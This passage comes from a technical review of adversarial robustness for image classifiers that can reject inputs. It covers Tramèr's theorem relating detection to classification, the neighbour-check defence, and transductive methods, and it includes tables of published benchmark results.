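For the proof, take an image x that the classifier labels correctly everywhere within ε/2. None of these neighbours has a different label, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose the detector accepted some x̂ within ε of x and gave it a wrong label. The classifier would then have to give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. But the point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels it correctly because it is close to x. This is a contradiction, so no such x̂ exists. (Tramèr states the result for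 any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point. There always is one for the l-infinity and l2 norms.)

On the line, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 10 produces the same detector as the first example, which rejects inputs from 6 to 14 because they are within 4 of the switch. It therefore rejects a clean cat image at 7, even though the classifier labels that image correctly. In general, the detector accepts and correctly labels a clean image only if the classifier correctly labels every input within ε/2 of it, so the detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

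Hou and Liu's network trained at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 84.07% and a robust accuracy of 65.71% at 4/255 and 43.10% at 8/255. If those figures are close to the true values, an exact neighbour check would give a detector whose robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 is about 66%, almost 23 points more than the network achieves without rejection. Clean accuracy would drop by 18 points, to the same 66%.

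Tramèr says the theorems prove that a detection option does not help robustness, "or at least, not much". That understates the factor of two. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a confidence threshold added only 2.4 points to a PGD-trained network, so the theorems allow for rejectors far better than existing ones.

### Error-detecting and error-correcting codes

The factor of two also appears in coding theory, which studies how to send messages over unreliable channels. Suppose a sender repeats each bit five times, so the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. One to four flipped bits always leave an invalid message, so the receiver can detect the damage. To correct the message, the receiver picks the valid message that differs in the fewest places, which works for up to two flipped bits. With three flips, 00000 might become 11100, which is closer to 11111, so the receiver would pick the wrong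 message.

Tramèr compares a clean image to a valid message and a perturbation to flipped bits. Searching for an accepted input near a rejected one is then like looking for the nearest valid message. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a code's designer chooses valid messages that are far apart, whereas a detector has to learn from examples which images to accept.

### Can a slow classifier be more robust?

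Neither construction is practical. There are far too many possible inputs within the budget to check, and for a neural network the search is a hard optimisation problem with many local solutions. PGD can search for a differently classified neighbour, but it may miss one that exists. A detector based on such an incomplete search loses the guarantee, though it may still work in practice.

A good detector therefore implies only a good slow classifier. This would be unsurprising if slow classifiers were much easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr says nobody knows whether they are, but gives reasons to doubt it. Schmidt and colleagues proved for a simple problem that robustness requires more training data, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new images. The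 constructions need no extra training data, because they only change what happens when the model receives an input.

Later evidence supports this view. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation for each input and found none significantly better than an ordinary robust network. Progress since 2022 has come mostly from generated training images and larger networks, which take more computation during training.

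Limits that hold for every classifier, however slow, also carry over to detectors. For example, Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off between clean and robust accuracy must hold for detectors at twice the budget. (Tramèr gives half the budget, apparently by mistake.) Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to compute don't carry over to detectors, because the classifier built from a detector is slow anyway.

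### Checking a claim of 90%

Tramèr illustrates the theorems with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The second is that a defence with a reject option has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra images reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted the first claim. The second is harder to judge because detectors had no established record. But the theorems show that it implies a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, so it deserves the same doubt.

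The comparison needs updating because classifiers have improved. RobustBench tests its CIFAR-10 models only at 8/255, and there seems to be no current record for 4/255. The highest accuracy at 8/255 is 74.97%, achieved by Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which has a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between these two figures.

Older models allow a rough estimate of the robust accuracy of Wu and colleagues' model at 4/255. The 2021 classifier had about 64% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 88.5% clean accuracy, so its 79% at 4/255 was about 60% of the way from the first figure to the second. For Hou and Liu's network, the share was 55%. The same proportions would put Wu and colleagues' model at 86% to 88%. A claim of 90% with detection at 8/255 would therefore still imply a record, but by a few points instead of 11. It would need careful testing, but it would no longer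 deserve the near-certain disbelief it did in 2021.

Human performance doesn't rule the claim out either. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy is limited to about 90% on images with changes of up to 8/255, and changes half as large should leave fewer images unrecognisable.

A claim of 90% with detection at 16/255, however, would imply a classifier that matches human accuracy at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training such a classifier with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

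### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the same check to 14 published detectors. Where the designers had reported only separate error rates, he added the shares of clean images misclassified, clean images rejected and attacks missed. For example, a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had rates of 5%, 20% and 19% on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 4. These add up to 44%, so the designers were in effect claiming at least 56% robust accuracy with detection. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 2.

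Adding the rates counts some images twice, so the real claims may have been even stronger. The table gives some of the comparisons.

| Dataset | Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 (l-infinity) | at least 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 (l-infinity) | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (l-infinity) | at least 66% | 79% |
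| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (l-infinity) | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 (l-infinity) | at least 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (l2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 (l-infinity) | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 (l-infinity) | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 (l-infinity) | at least 7% | 5% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, but none of the designers had mentioned such a breakthrough. The exceptions were one detector that scored 66% on CIFAR-10 and one that scored 30% on ImageNet. A claim that passes this check may still be false, because the detector may fail against a better attack.

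A lead of 7% over 5% could disappear with a slightly better classifier, but some of the claims are still implausible today. The claim of 81% at 20/255 implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255, while the best known classifier has 75% at the easier 8/255. The claim of 96% at 4/255 requires a clean accuracy of at least 96%, slightly above that of Wu and colleagues' model.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Others tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. Raghuram and colleagues reported good results on MNIST under adaptive attacks with an l2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often replace a digit with an image of a different one, which no detector could recognize as an attack.

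### Methods with proofs

Weak attacks can't exaggerate the robustness of a method that comes with a proof. Tramèr compared one such method, Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector, with the best provable classifier he knew of.

| Detector's budget | Proven accuracy with detection | Proven accuracy of the classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures nearly match, as expected if detection at ε and classification at ε/2 are equally hard. But two pairs of results are limited evidence, and Tramèr notes that the theorems matter less for provable methods. Unlimited computation clearly helps those methods, because with it they could verify any robust classifier by checking every input within the budget.

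Provable classifiers also make the second construction practical. The detector accepts an input if a proof shows that the classifier's label stays the same everywhere within ε/2, and rejects it otherwise. With the classifier in the table, this would guarantee 39% accuracy with detection at 8/255, slightly more than the detector trained for the purpose. But clean accuracy would also be only 39%, compared with 44% for Sheikholeslami and colleagues' network.

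### Is a rejector an easier thing to learn?

Pang and colleagues replied to Tramèr's argument with their estimate of how hard rectified confidence is to learn. They expected the second head to be accurate enough on 70% to 90% of test images, which is well above the robust accuracy of classifiers at the time. They concluded that the rejector could be easier to learn than a robust classifier.

The argument doesn't conflict with the theorems because it concerns a different task. The 70% to 90% refers to single test images, whereas Tramèr's detector must handle every perturbed version of an image. For that harder task, Pang and colleagues expected no more than provable defences achieve, which is close to Tramèr's conclusion. The estimate is also weak evidence that rejection is easy, because it is based on comparing rejection to telling 20 classes apart, which should be harder than telling apart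 the classifier's ten. The gain Pang and colleagues measured over a plain confidence threshold, about one point under PGD, is far too small to test the theorems.

### Guarantees for a batch of arbitrary inputs

Other theoretical results are much more favourable to rejection. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the perturbation budget altogether and let the attacker submit any inputs at all. In return, the learner sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to reject. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

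1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled training examples.
2. Receive the test batch, which the attacker may have chosen with full knowledge of h.
3. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
4. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat step 3 until no such classifier is left.

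If the training data do not determine an input's label, some other classifier will label it differently from h. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the share of test inputs that are accepted but misclassified, plus the share of ordinary inputs that are rejected, is at most about √(d/n). Here n is the number of training examples and also the number of test inputs, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of classifier can label in every possible combination. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that some classifier of this type labels every input correctly.

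The algorithm must see the test batch because an attacker who finds one misclassified input that the rejector accepts can submit it thousands of times. A rejector fixed in advance will accept every copy, but in the batch the copies form a suspicious cluster that the algorithm can reject. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that learning in this setting is provably impossible without unlabelled test examples.

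These guarantees are compatible with Tramèr's theorems because they cover only the inputs in the batch. Converting Rejectron into a classifier would involve searching around a rejected input for an accepted neighbour. That neighbour would not be in the batch, so its label could be wrong. The guarantees are also of limited use for a system that must answer each input as it arrives, although Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a system could review its answers daily.

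### An attacker who cannot choose the direction

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that a reject option can let a classifier withstand attacks that would otherwise defeat it. Their attack model concerns a network's internal features, the numbers its last layer uses to compute the scores. A tiny change to an image can shift these features a long way, so the attacker may move them any distance, but only along a randomly drawn direction or, more generally, within a random subspace. The attacker knows this direction, which the classifier is not given.

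A classifier that always returns a label cannot withstand this attack. In a ball around the data so large that centring it on a different data point hardly changes which inputs it contains, at least one class takes up no more than half of the volume. If an attacker starts from an image of that class and moves in a random direction, the probability of reaching a different label somewhere along the way is at least close to one half, wherever the classifier's decision boundaries lie.

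With a reject option, the model can return the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise reject the input. To cause an accepted error, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training example of another class. If the only such example is 10τ away, a random line has a 6.4% chance of doing so in two dimensions and a 0.5% chance in three, and each further dimension reduces the chance more than tenfold. Networks have hundreds of features, so the attacker nearly always fails if the classes are well separated. The rule must still accept most clean images, which requires training examples within τ of them.

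This is compatible with Tramèr's claim that detection and classification are nearly equivalent, because his theorems assume that the attacker can reach everything within a fixed distance. Rejection has an advantage here because the attacker's direction is unknown. If it were known, the classifier could search back along the same line for an accepted input and recover the label, much as in Tramèr's first construction. Otherwise, it would have to search in every direction and would find accepted examples of every class. An attacker with an ordinary l-infinity budget chooses the direction freely, so Balcan and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to PGD attacks at 8/255.

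The theorems also do not cover attacks that put stickers on a road sign. The usual measure of such an attack is the number of adjacent pixels it changes. Two small stickers in different places do not add up to one larger sticker, so the step in the proof that adds two distances of ε/2 fails. Whether detection is easier than classification for these attacks is an open question.

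## Does rejecting inputs near the decision boundary work?

Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary has improved PGD-trained networks more than the other reject options tested alongside it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Chen and colleagues used it to raise robust accuracy with detection from 47.6% to 56.7%, while a confidence threshold reached 50.0%. Their method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), is a practical version of Tramèr's detector, which rejects any input with a differently classified neighbour. An exact search for such a neighbour would take far too long, so CPR searches with a short run of PGD.

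### A small attack on every input

The classifier handles each input x, attacked or not, as follows:

1. Predict the class of x.
2. Starting from x, run PGD for a fixed number of steps to make that class less probable, staying within a small radius of x.
3. Predict the class of the resulting image. If it differs from the class in step 1, reject x. Otherwise, return the class from step 1.

The search tries to change the network's prediction, so it doesn't need the correct label. It has no random start, so the same input always gets the same decision. The check needs no training and works with any classifier, although Chen and colleagues used it only on networks trained with PGD or TRADES.

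An attacker who pushes an image just across the boundary will usually fail, because the search finds the original class nearby. To get an error accepted, the attacker has to reach a point where the search finds only the wrong class in every direction it tries. The search tests for a nearby boundary directly, while a confidence threshold is only an indirect measure of how close the boundary is.

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Chen and colleagues used a radius of 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) and ten steps of 0.001. For MNIST, they used a radius of 0.1 and twenty steps of 0.01. They chose the radius so that the check would reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images in a held-out set, or 1% on MNIST. With ten steps, each answer takes ten gradient computations and two ordinary predictions. If a gradient takes three times as long as a prediction, that is about 32 times as long as a single prediction.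 This is much faster than searching for a more confident neighbour, which takes 5,000 gradient computations, but it may still be too slow for a system that must answer immediately.

### What an exact search would guarantee

Chen and colleagues proved that a good selective classifier exists whenever a good enough ordinary classifier does. Take any classifier f without a reject option, and let f_δ reject every input within δε of f's decision boundary, for some δ between 0 and 1. Then for every α between 0 and 1,

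R^rej_ε(f_δ, α) ≤ R_ε′(f), where ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

The left side is 100% minus the height of f_δ's robustness curve at α, and the right side is the ordinary robust error of f at budget ε′.

The proof covers the two ways f_δ can fail on an image. If f_δ rejects or misclassifies an input within αε of the image, then f must make an error within (α + δ)ε of the image. If f_δ accepts and misclassifies a point within ε of the image, then f mislabels everything within δε of that point. This region includes points up to δε closer to the image, so f makes an error within (1 − δ)ε of the image. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but the argument works for any number. Setting α = 0 and δ = ½ gives Tramèr's result that detection at ε is possible whenever classification at ε/2 is.

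In their example, f classifies every clean image correctly, and every image is at least three quarters of the budget from the boundary, which is 6/255 for a budget of 8/255. With δ = ¼, f_δ rejects everything within 2/255 of the boundary. A perturbation of up to 4/255 leaves the image at least 2/255 from the boundary, so f_δ still classifies it correctly. A perturbation of 8/255 can carry the image across the boundary, but by no more than 2/255, so f_δ rejects it. The robust error with detection is therefore zero, even if rejecting perturbations of up to half the budget counts as an error. Without rejection, the attacker succeeds on every image within 8/255 of the boundary, which could be all of them.

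Rejecting images slightly further away incurs a loss. The table continues the example, assuming that the attacker can move straight across the boundary. It uses the ramp loss with t = 1, under which rejecting a perturbation of size r incurs a loss of 1 − r/ε.

| Distance of the image from the boundary | Loss without rejection | Smallest perturbation that f_δ rejects | Loss with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
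| 5/255 | 1 | 3/255 | 1 (accepted error) |
| 7/255 | 1 | 5/255 | 0.375 |
| 9/255 | 0 | 7/255 | 0.125 |
| 11/255 | 0 | None within the budget | 0 |

The check helps on images between 6/255 and 8/255 from the boundary and hurts on those between 8/255 and 10/255, where the plain classifier was already safe. Whether it helps overall depends on how many images fall in each range and how bad a rejection is.

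### The full comparison

Chen and colleagues tested their check against five other schemes. The table gives the total robust loss with no penalty for rejecting a perturbed image, so it counts only accepted errors and rejected clean images. This equals 1 minus the robust accuracy with detection. The rows without rejection, from their appendix, show how much rejection helps each scheme.

| Scheme | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
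|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no rejection | 0.153 | 1.000 | 0.549 | 0.883 | 0.524 | 0.892 |
| PGD training, confidence threshold | 0.084 | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.882 | 0.500 | 0.895 |
| PGD training, neighbour check | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.442 | 0.853 | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES, no rejection | 0.107 | 1.000 | 0.480 | 0.877 | 0.513 | 0.848 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.471 | 0.874 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
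| TRADES, neighbour check | 0.042 | 0.133 | 0.380 | 0.813 | 0.429 | 0.781 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.885 | 0.512 | 0.887 |
| Confidence-calibrated training (CCAT) | 0.168 | 0.245 | 0.547 | 0.945 | 0.723 | 0.912 |
| Extra class for abstaining | 0.135 | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.903 | 0.533 | 0.905 |

Out of 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, the confidence threshold reduces the number lost by 24 compared with the plain PGD-trained network, and the neighbour check reduces it by 91. At 16/255, twice the training budget, the threshold makes the result slightly worse because the clean images it rejects outnumber the errors it prevents, while the neighbour check still reduces the number lost by 63. With either training method, the neighbour check has the lowest loss in every column.

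The other schemes change the training itself, so there is no otherwise identical model without rejection to compare them with. Against plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, rectified confidence is about one point better, the abstaining class one point worse and CCAT 20 points worse. The abstaining class is Sheikholeslami and colleagues' method, but Chen and colleagues trained it with PGD instead of interval bounds, so its result comes without a proof. This version rejected only 2% of clean images.

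On CIFAR-10, the check rejected 9.6% of clean images and the threshold rejected 13.0%, so the check's advantage does not come from rejecting more of them. The share of all clean images that got the right label fell from 84.8% without rejection to 80.5% with the check and 78.8% with the threshold. But the threshold caught nearly half of the network's mistakes on clean images, while the check caught about a third.

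The robustness figures come from a single training run and 1,000 test images, which gives each figure a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The threshold's 2.4-point gain could partly be luck, but the check's gain on CIFAR-10 is much larger and appears again on SVHN.

Any test of the check also depends on the attacks. Chen and colleagues designed some attacks to find errors that the check would accept, which are images that the network confidently assigns to the same wrong class before and after the check's search. They designed others to make the check reject slightly perturbed images, either by lowering the network's confidence or by making the two predictions disagree. They counted an image as lost if any attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with detection was 57.4% under the strongest single attack and 56.7% under all the attacks together. The small difference is reassuring,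 since the attacks in CCAT's original evaluation kept finding different errors.

### When rejecting a perturbed image does harm

If every rejection counts as an error, the check's score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 falls from 56.7% to 44.4%, about 3 points below the 47.6% of the same network without a reject option. By the theorem's analysis, the break-even point is α = 1 − δ. A radius of 0.0055 makes δ about 0.18, so the check should help as long as rejecting perturbations larger than about 6.6/255 is acceptable. Even with the ramp loss for t = 1, which penalises all rejections except those at the full budget, the check has a loss of 0.464, compared with 0.515 for the threshold and 0.524 without rejection.

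MNIST is the exception. The table gives the losses for PGD training at a budget of 0.3. A smaller t raises the loss for rejecting a large perturbation.

| Cost of rejecting a perturbed digit | No rejection | Confidence threshold | Neighbour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.153 | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.059 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 0.153 | 0.097 | 0.133 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 0.153 | 0.117 | 0.295 |

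Chen and colleagues explain that slightly perturbed digits are easy to classify, while the check tends to reject heavily perturbed ones. The plain network correctly classifies 84.7% of digits under attacks of 0.3 but none under attacks of 0.4, so most digits lie between 0.3 and 0.4 from the boundary. With a radius of 0.1, the check starts rejecting such a digit at a perturbation between 0.2 and 0.3, even though the plain network would still classify it correctly. If every rejection counts as an error, the score falls to 12.3%, and to 0.4% for the TRADES-trained network.

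The same distances explain why the check does so well at 0.4. An attacker with that budget can push nearly every digit across the boundary but can rarely push one 0.1 beyond it, so the check rejects most of the attacked digits.

### Is the gain as large as theory allows?

By the theorem, an exact check with a radius of 1.4/255 would be at least as robust to attacks of 8/255 as the plain classifier is to attacks of 6.6/255. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy at 6.6/255, but Hou and Liu's network, trained at 8/255, lost about 22.6 points of accuracy between attacks of 4/255 and 8/255. If that loss is spread evenly, reducing the attack by 1.4/255 would raise accuracy by about 8 points. The measured gain of 9.1 points is close to this estimate, so it is believable. A gain of 30 points from such a small radius would have suggested that the attack was weak.

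A larger radius could help more, up to half the perturbation budget. Beyond that, the check loses more by rejecting clean images than it gains by stopping additional attacks. Chen and colleagues kept the radius small because they capped how many correct clean predictions the check could reject. In their tests, a larger radius improved robust accuracy with detection but also made the check reject more clean and slightly perturbed images.

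Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024) directly compared the same kind of check with the half-budget limit in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*. They trained networks with PGD at 4/255 and used 8/255 attacks on the versions with the check.

| Dataset and network | No check, attacked at 4/255 | With check, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 60.2% | 60.1% |
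| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The match is striking, and perhaps suspiciously close. Palumbo and colleagues generally set the radius to a quarter of the budget, which guarantees only the plain network's accuracy at 6/255. The check may do better than its guarantee because a misclassified region near an image may be too narrow for an attacker to use, but the attack may also have missed some errors. Their other results for PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks with a check vary widely, from 45.8% in a comparison of attacks to 63.4% in their main comparison of defences.

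They tested their attack on modified networks in which a successful perturbation was known to exist. On CIFAR-10, it found one in about 97% of cases, but random guessing did so in about 82%, so the test was easy. Four members of the team had also worked on the original check, and no outside group seems to have published a re-test.

### Adapting to the test inputs

Palumbo and colleagues' main proposal combines the check with transductive learning. The defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering, can retrain the network on them, and has to label only that batch. The attacker may already have perturbed these inputs, but only within the budget, whereas in Goldwasser and colleagues' setting the attacker can submit anything. Mislabelling an accepted input counts as an error, and so does rejecting an unperturbed input, but rejecting a perturbed one does not.

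Their theorem assumes that some classifier of the chosen type makes no errors under perturbations of up to two thirds of the budget. With n training and n test examples and a VC dimension of d, any selective classifier that their procedure returns then has, with probability at least 1 − p, an error of at most

( d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/p) ) / n

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and p = 0.01, this is about 0.2%. The corresponding result for transduction without rejection requires a classifier that makes no errors at twice the budget, a condition three times as strict. The bound for rejection without transduction grows exponentially with d instead of linearly.

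The proof uses a check with a radius of ε/3. Suppose the attacker moves an image by ε, and the network gives the right label everywhere within ε/3 of the point a third of the way along. This region touches the region that the check examines around the attacked image. If the check accepts the attacked image, both regions must have the same label, which is the right one.

The defender doesn't know where the intermediate point is, so the procedure looks for a network that is stable around every possible one. Such a network may not exist, and then the procedure can return nothing. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee a result only under the stricter condition that transduction alone requires. The bound is also of little use for deep networks, because their VC dimension is usually much larger than the number of training images.

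The practical version, TLDR, trains on the labelled images with ordinary and adversarial losses. In the second half of training, it also takes the network's own predictions on the test inputs as labels and adds a loss that makes those predictions stable under further perturbations. It then applies the neighbour check with a radius of a quarter of the budget. Training takes up to twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, and the defender must repeat it for every new batch of test inputs. Palumbo and colleagues suggest batches about as large as the training set, which rules out uses that need quick answers.

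### Attacking a model that does not exist yet

Against a transductive defence, an attacker must choose the perturbations before the defender trains the final network. Early defences of this kind looked strong because their designers attacked them as if the network were fixed. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021), the robust accuracy of RMC, which adjusts the network at test time, fell from 71.7% under the original attack to 39.6% under attacks that account for the adjustment. Those figures are for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. With an ordinary network, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 8.0%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) used such an attack to break earlier defences that had withstood AutoAttack, but also found that adversarial training on the test inputs did improve robustness.

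The attack simulates the defender's training, looks for perturbations that fool the resulting network, and repeats this with the new perturbations. Palumbo and colleagues ran ten rounds and changed the objective to seek errors that would pass the neighbour check. The attack could also leave an image unperturbed if the defender was likely to reject or misclassify it anyway. Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 include the following.

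| Defence | Adapts to test inputs | Can reject | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | No | No | 44.8% |
| PGD training with neighbour check | No | Yes | 63.4% |
| RMC | Yes | No | 39.6% |
| Transductive adversarial training | Yes | No | 54.1% |
| Rejectron | Yes | Yes | 14.5% |
| TLDR, 20 layers | Yes | Yes | 73.9% |
| TLDR, WRN-28-10 | Yes | Yes | 81.6% |

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, did badly despite its theoretical guarantee. Its best setting on CIFAR-10 effectively turned rejection off, and other settings scored near zero. On CIFAR-100, TLDR reached 57.9% with the larger network.

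Palumbo and colleagues compare TLDR's 81.6% with the 71.1% of the best ordinary classifier in their comparison, but the two face different attackers. The ordinary classifier's attacker knows its parameters, while TLDR's has to work with simulated copies. In Mądry and colleagues' early experiments, accuracy under seven-step PGD was 50.0% when the attack used the network's own parameters and 64.2% when it used a separately trained copy.

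Removing parts of TLDR suggests that adapting to the test inputs contributes little. The 20-layer network still reached 72.5% without the loss on those inputs, but only 51.6% without the check, whether or not it trained on the test inputs. On MNIST, training on the test inputs slightly lowered robust accuracy. Most of TLDR's advantage over plain PGD training therefore comes from the check, and some of the rest probably comes from training a fresh network that the attacker has not seen. A defender who can keep the parameters secret might get much of the benefit without retraining for each batch.

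### Rejecting every possible attack

A more cautious rule rejects every input that an attacker could have pushed across the boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, base such a rule on the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. If an attack changes the predicted class from k to j, then j scored no higher than k on the clean image. If L limits how fast the scores can change with the input, a perturbation of size at most ε can raise j's score relative to k's by at most cLε, where c is a constant. The attacked image therefore has a margin of at most cLε, so rejecting all inputs with margins that small catches every successful attack of this size, regardless of the attack method.

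For ordinary networks, the known values of L that hold everywhere are so large that the rule would reject almost every input. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate L near each input, so the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected all the successful attacks they tested, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those attacks. But with an l2 budget of 0.5, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean images. PGD training moves the decision boundary away from clean images, which lowered this rate to 32.2% while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

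Even a perfect version of this rule would not reduce robust error with detection. It is equivalent to a neighbour check with a radius equal to the full perturbation budget, so it rejects every clean image that an attacker could have pushed across the boundary. Those images already counted as errors without the rule, and rejecting them also counts as an error. The rule makes sense where accepting an error is much worse than rejecting a third of legitimate inputs, as it might be for a face-recognition lock that can ask for a password instead.

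Some recent detectors have larger reported gains than the neighbour check. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers and reports that, under an adaptive attack, its detector raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier from 55.88% to 83.08%, and that of a much weaker classifier from 6.84% to 77.44%. These figures seem to count attacked images that the classifier labels correctly or the detector flags, without subtracting rejected clean images, so they are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' results. If 77.44% were robust accuracy with detection, Tramèr's theorem would imply that the second system could be converted into a slow classifier with the same accuracy at half the perturbation budget, even though its underlying network has almost no robustness at the full budget. That would be remarkable, and an outside team should attack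 the detector before anyone relies on it.
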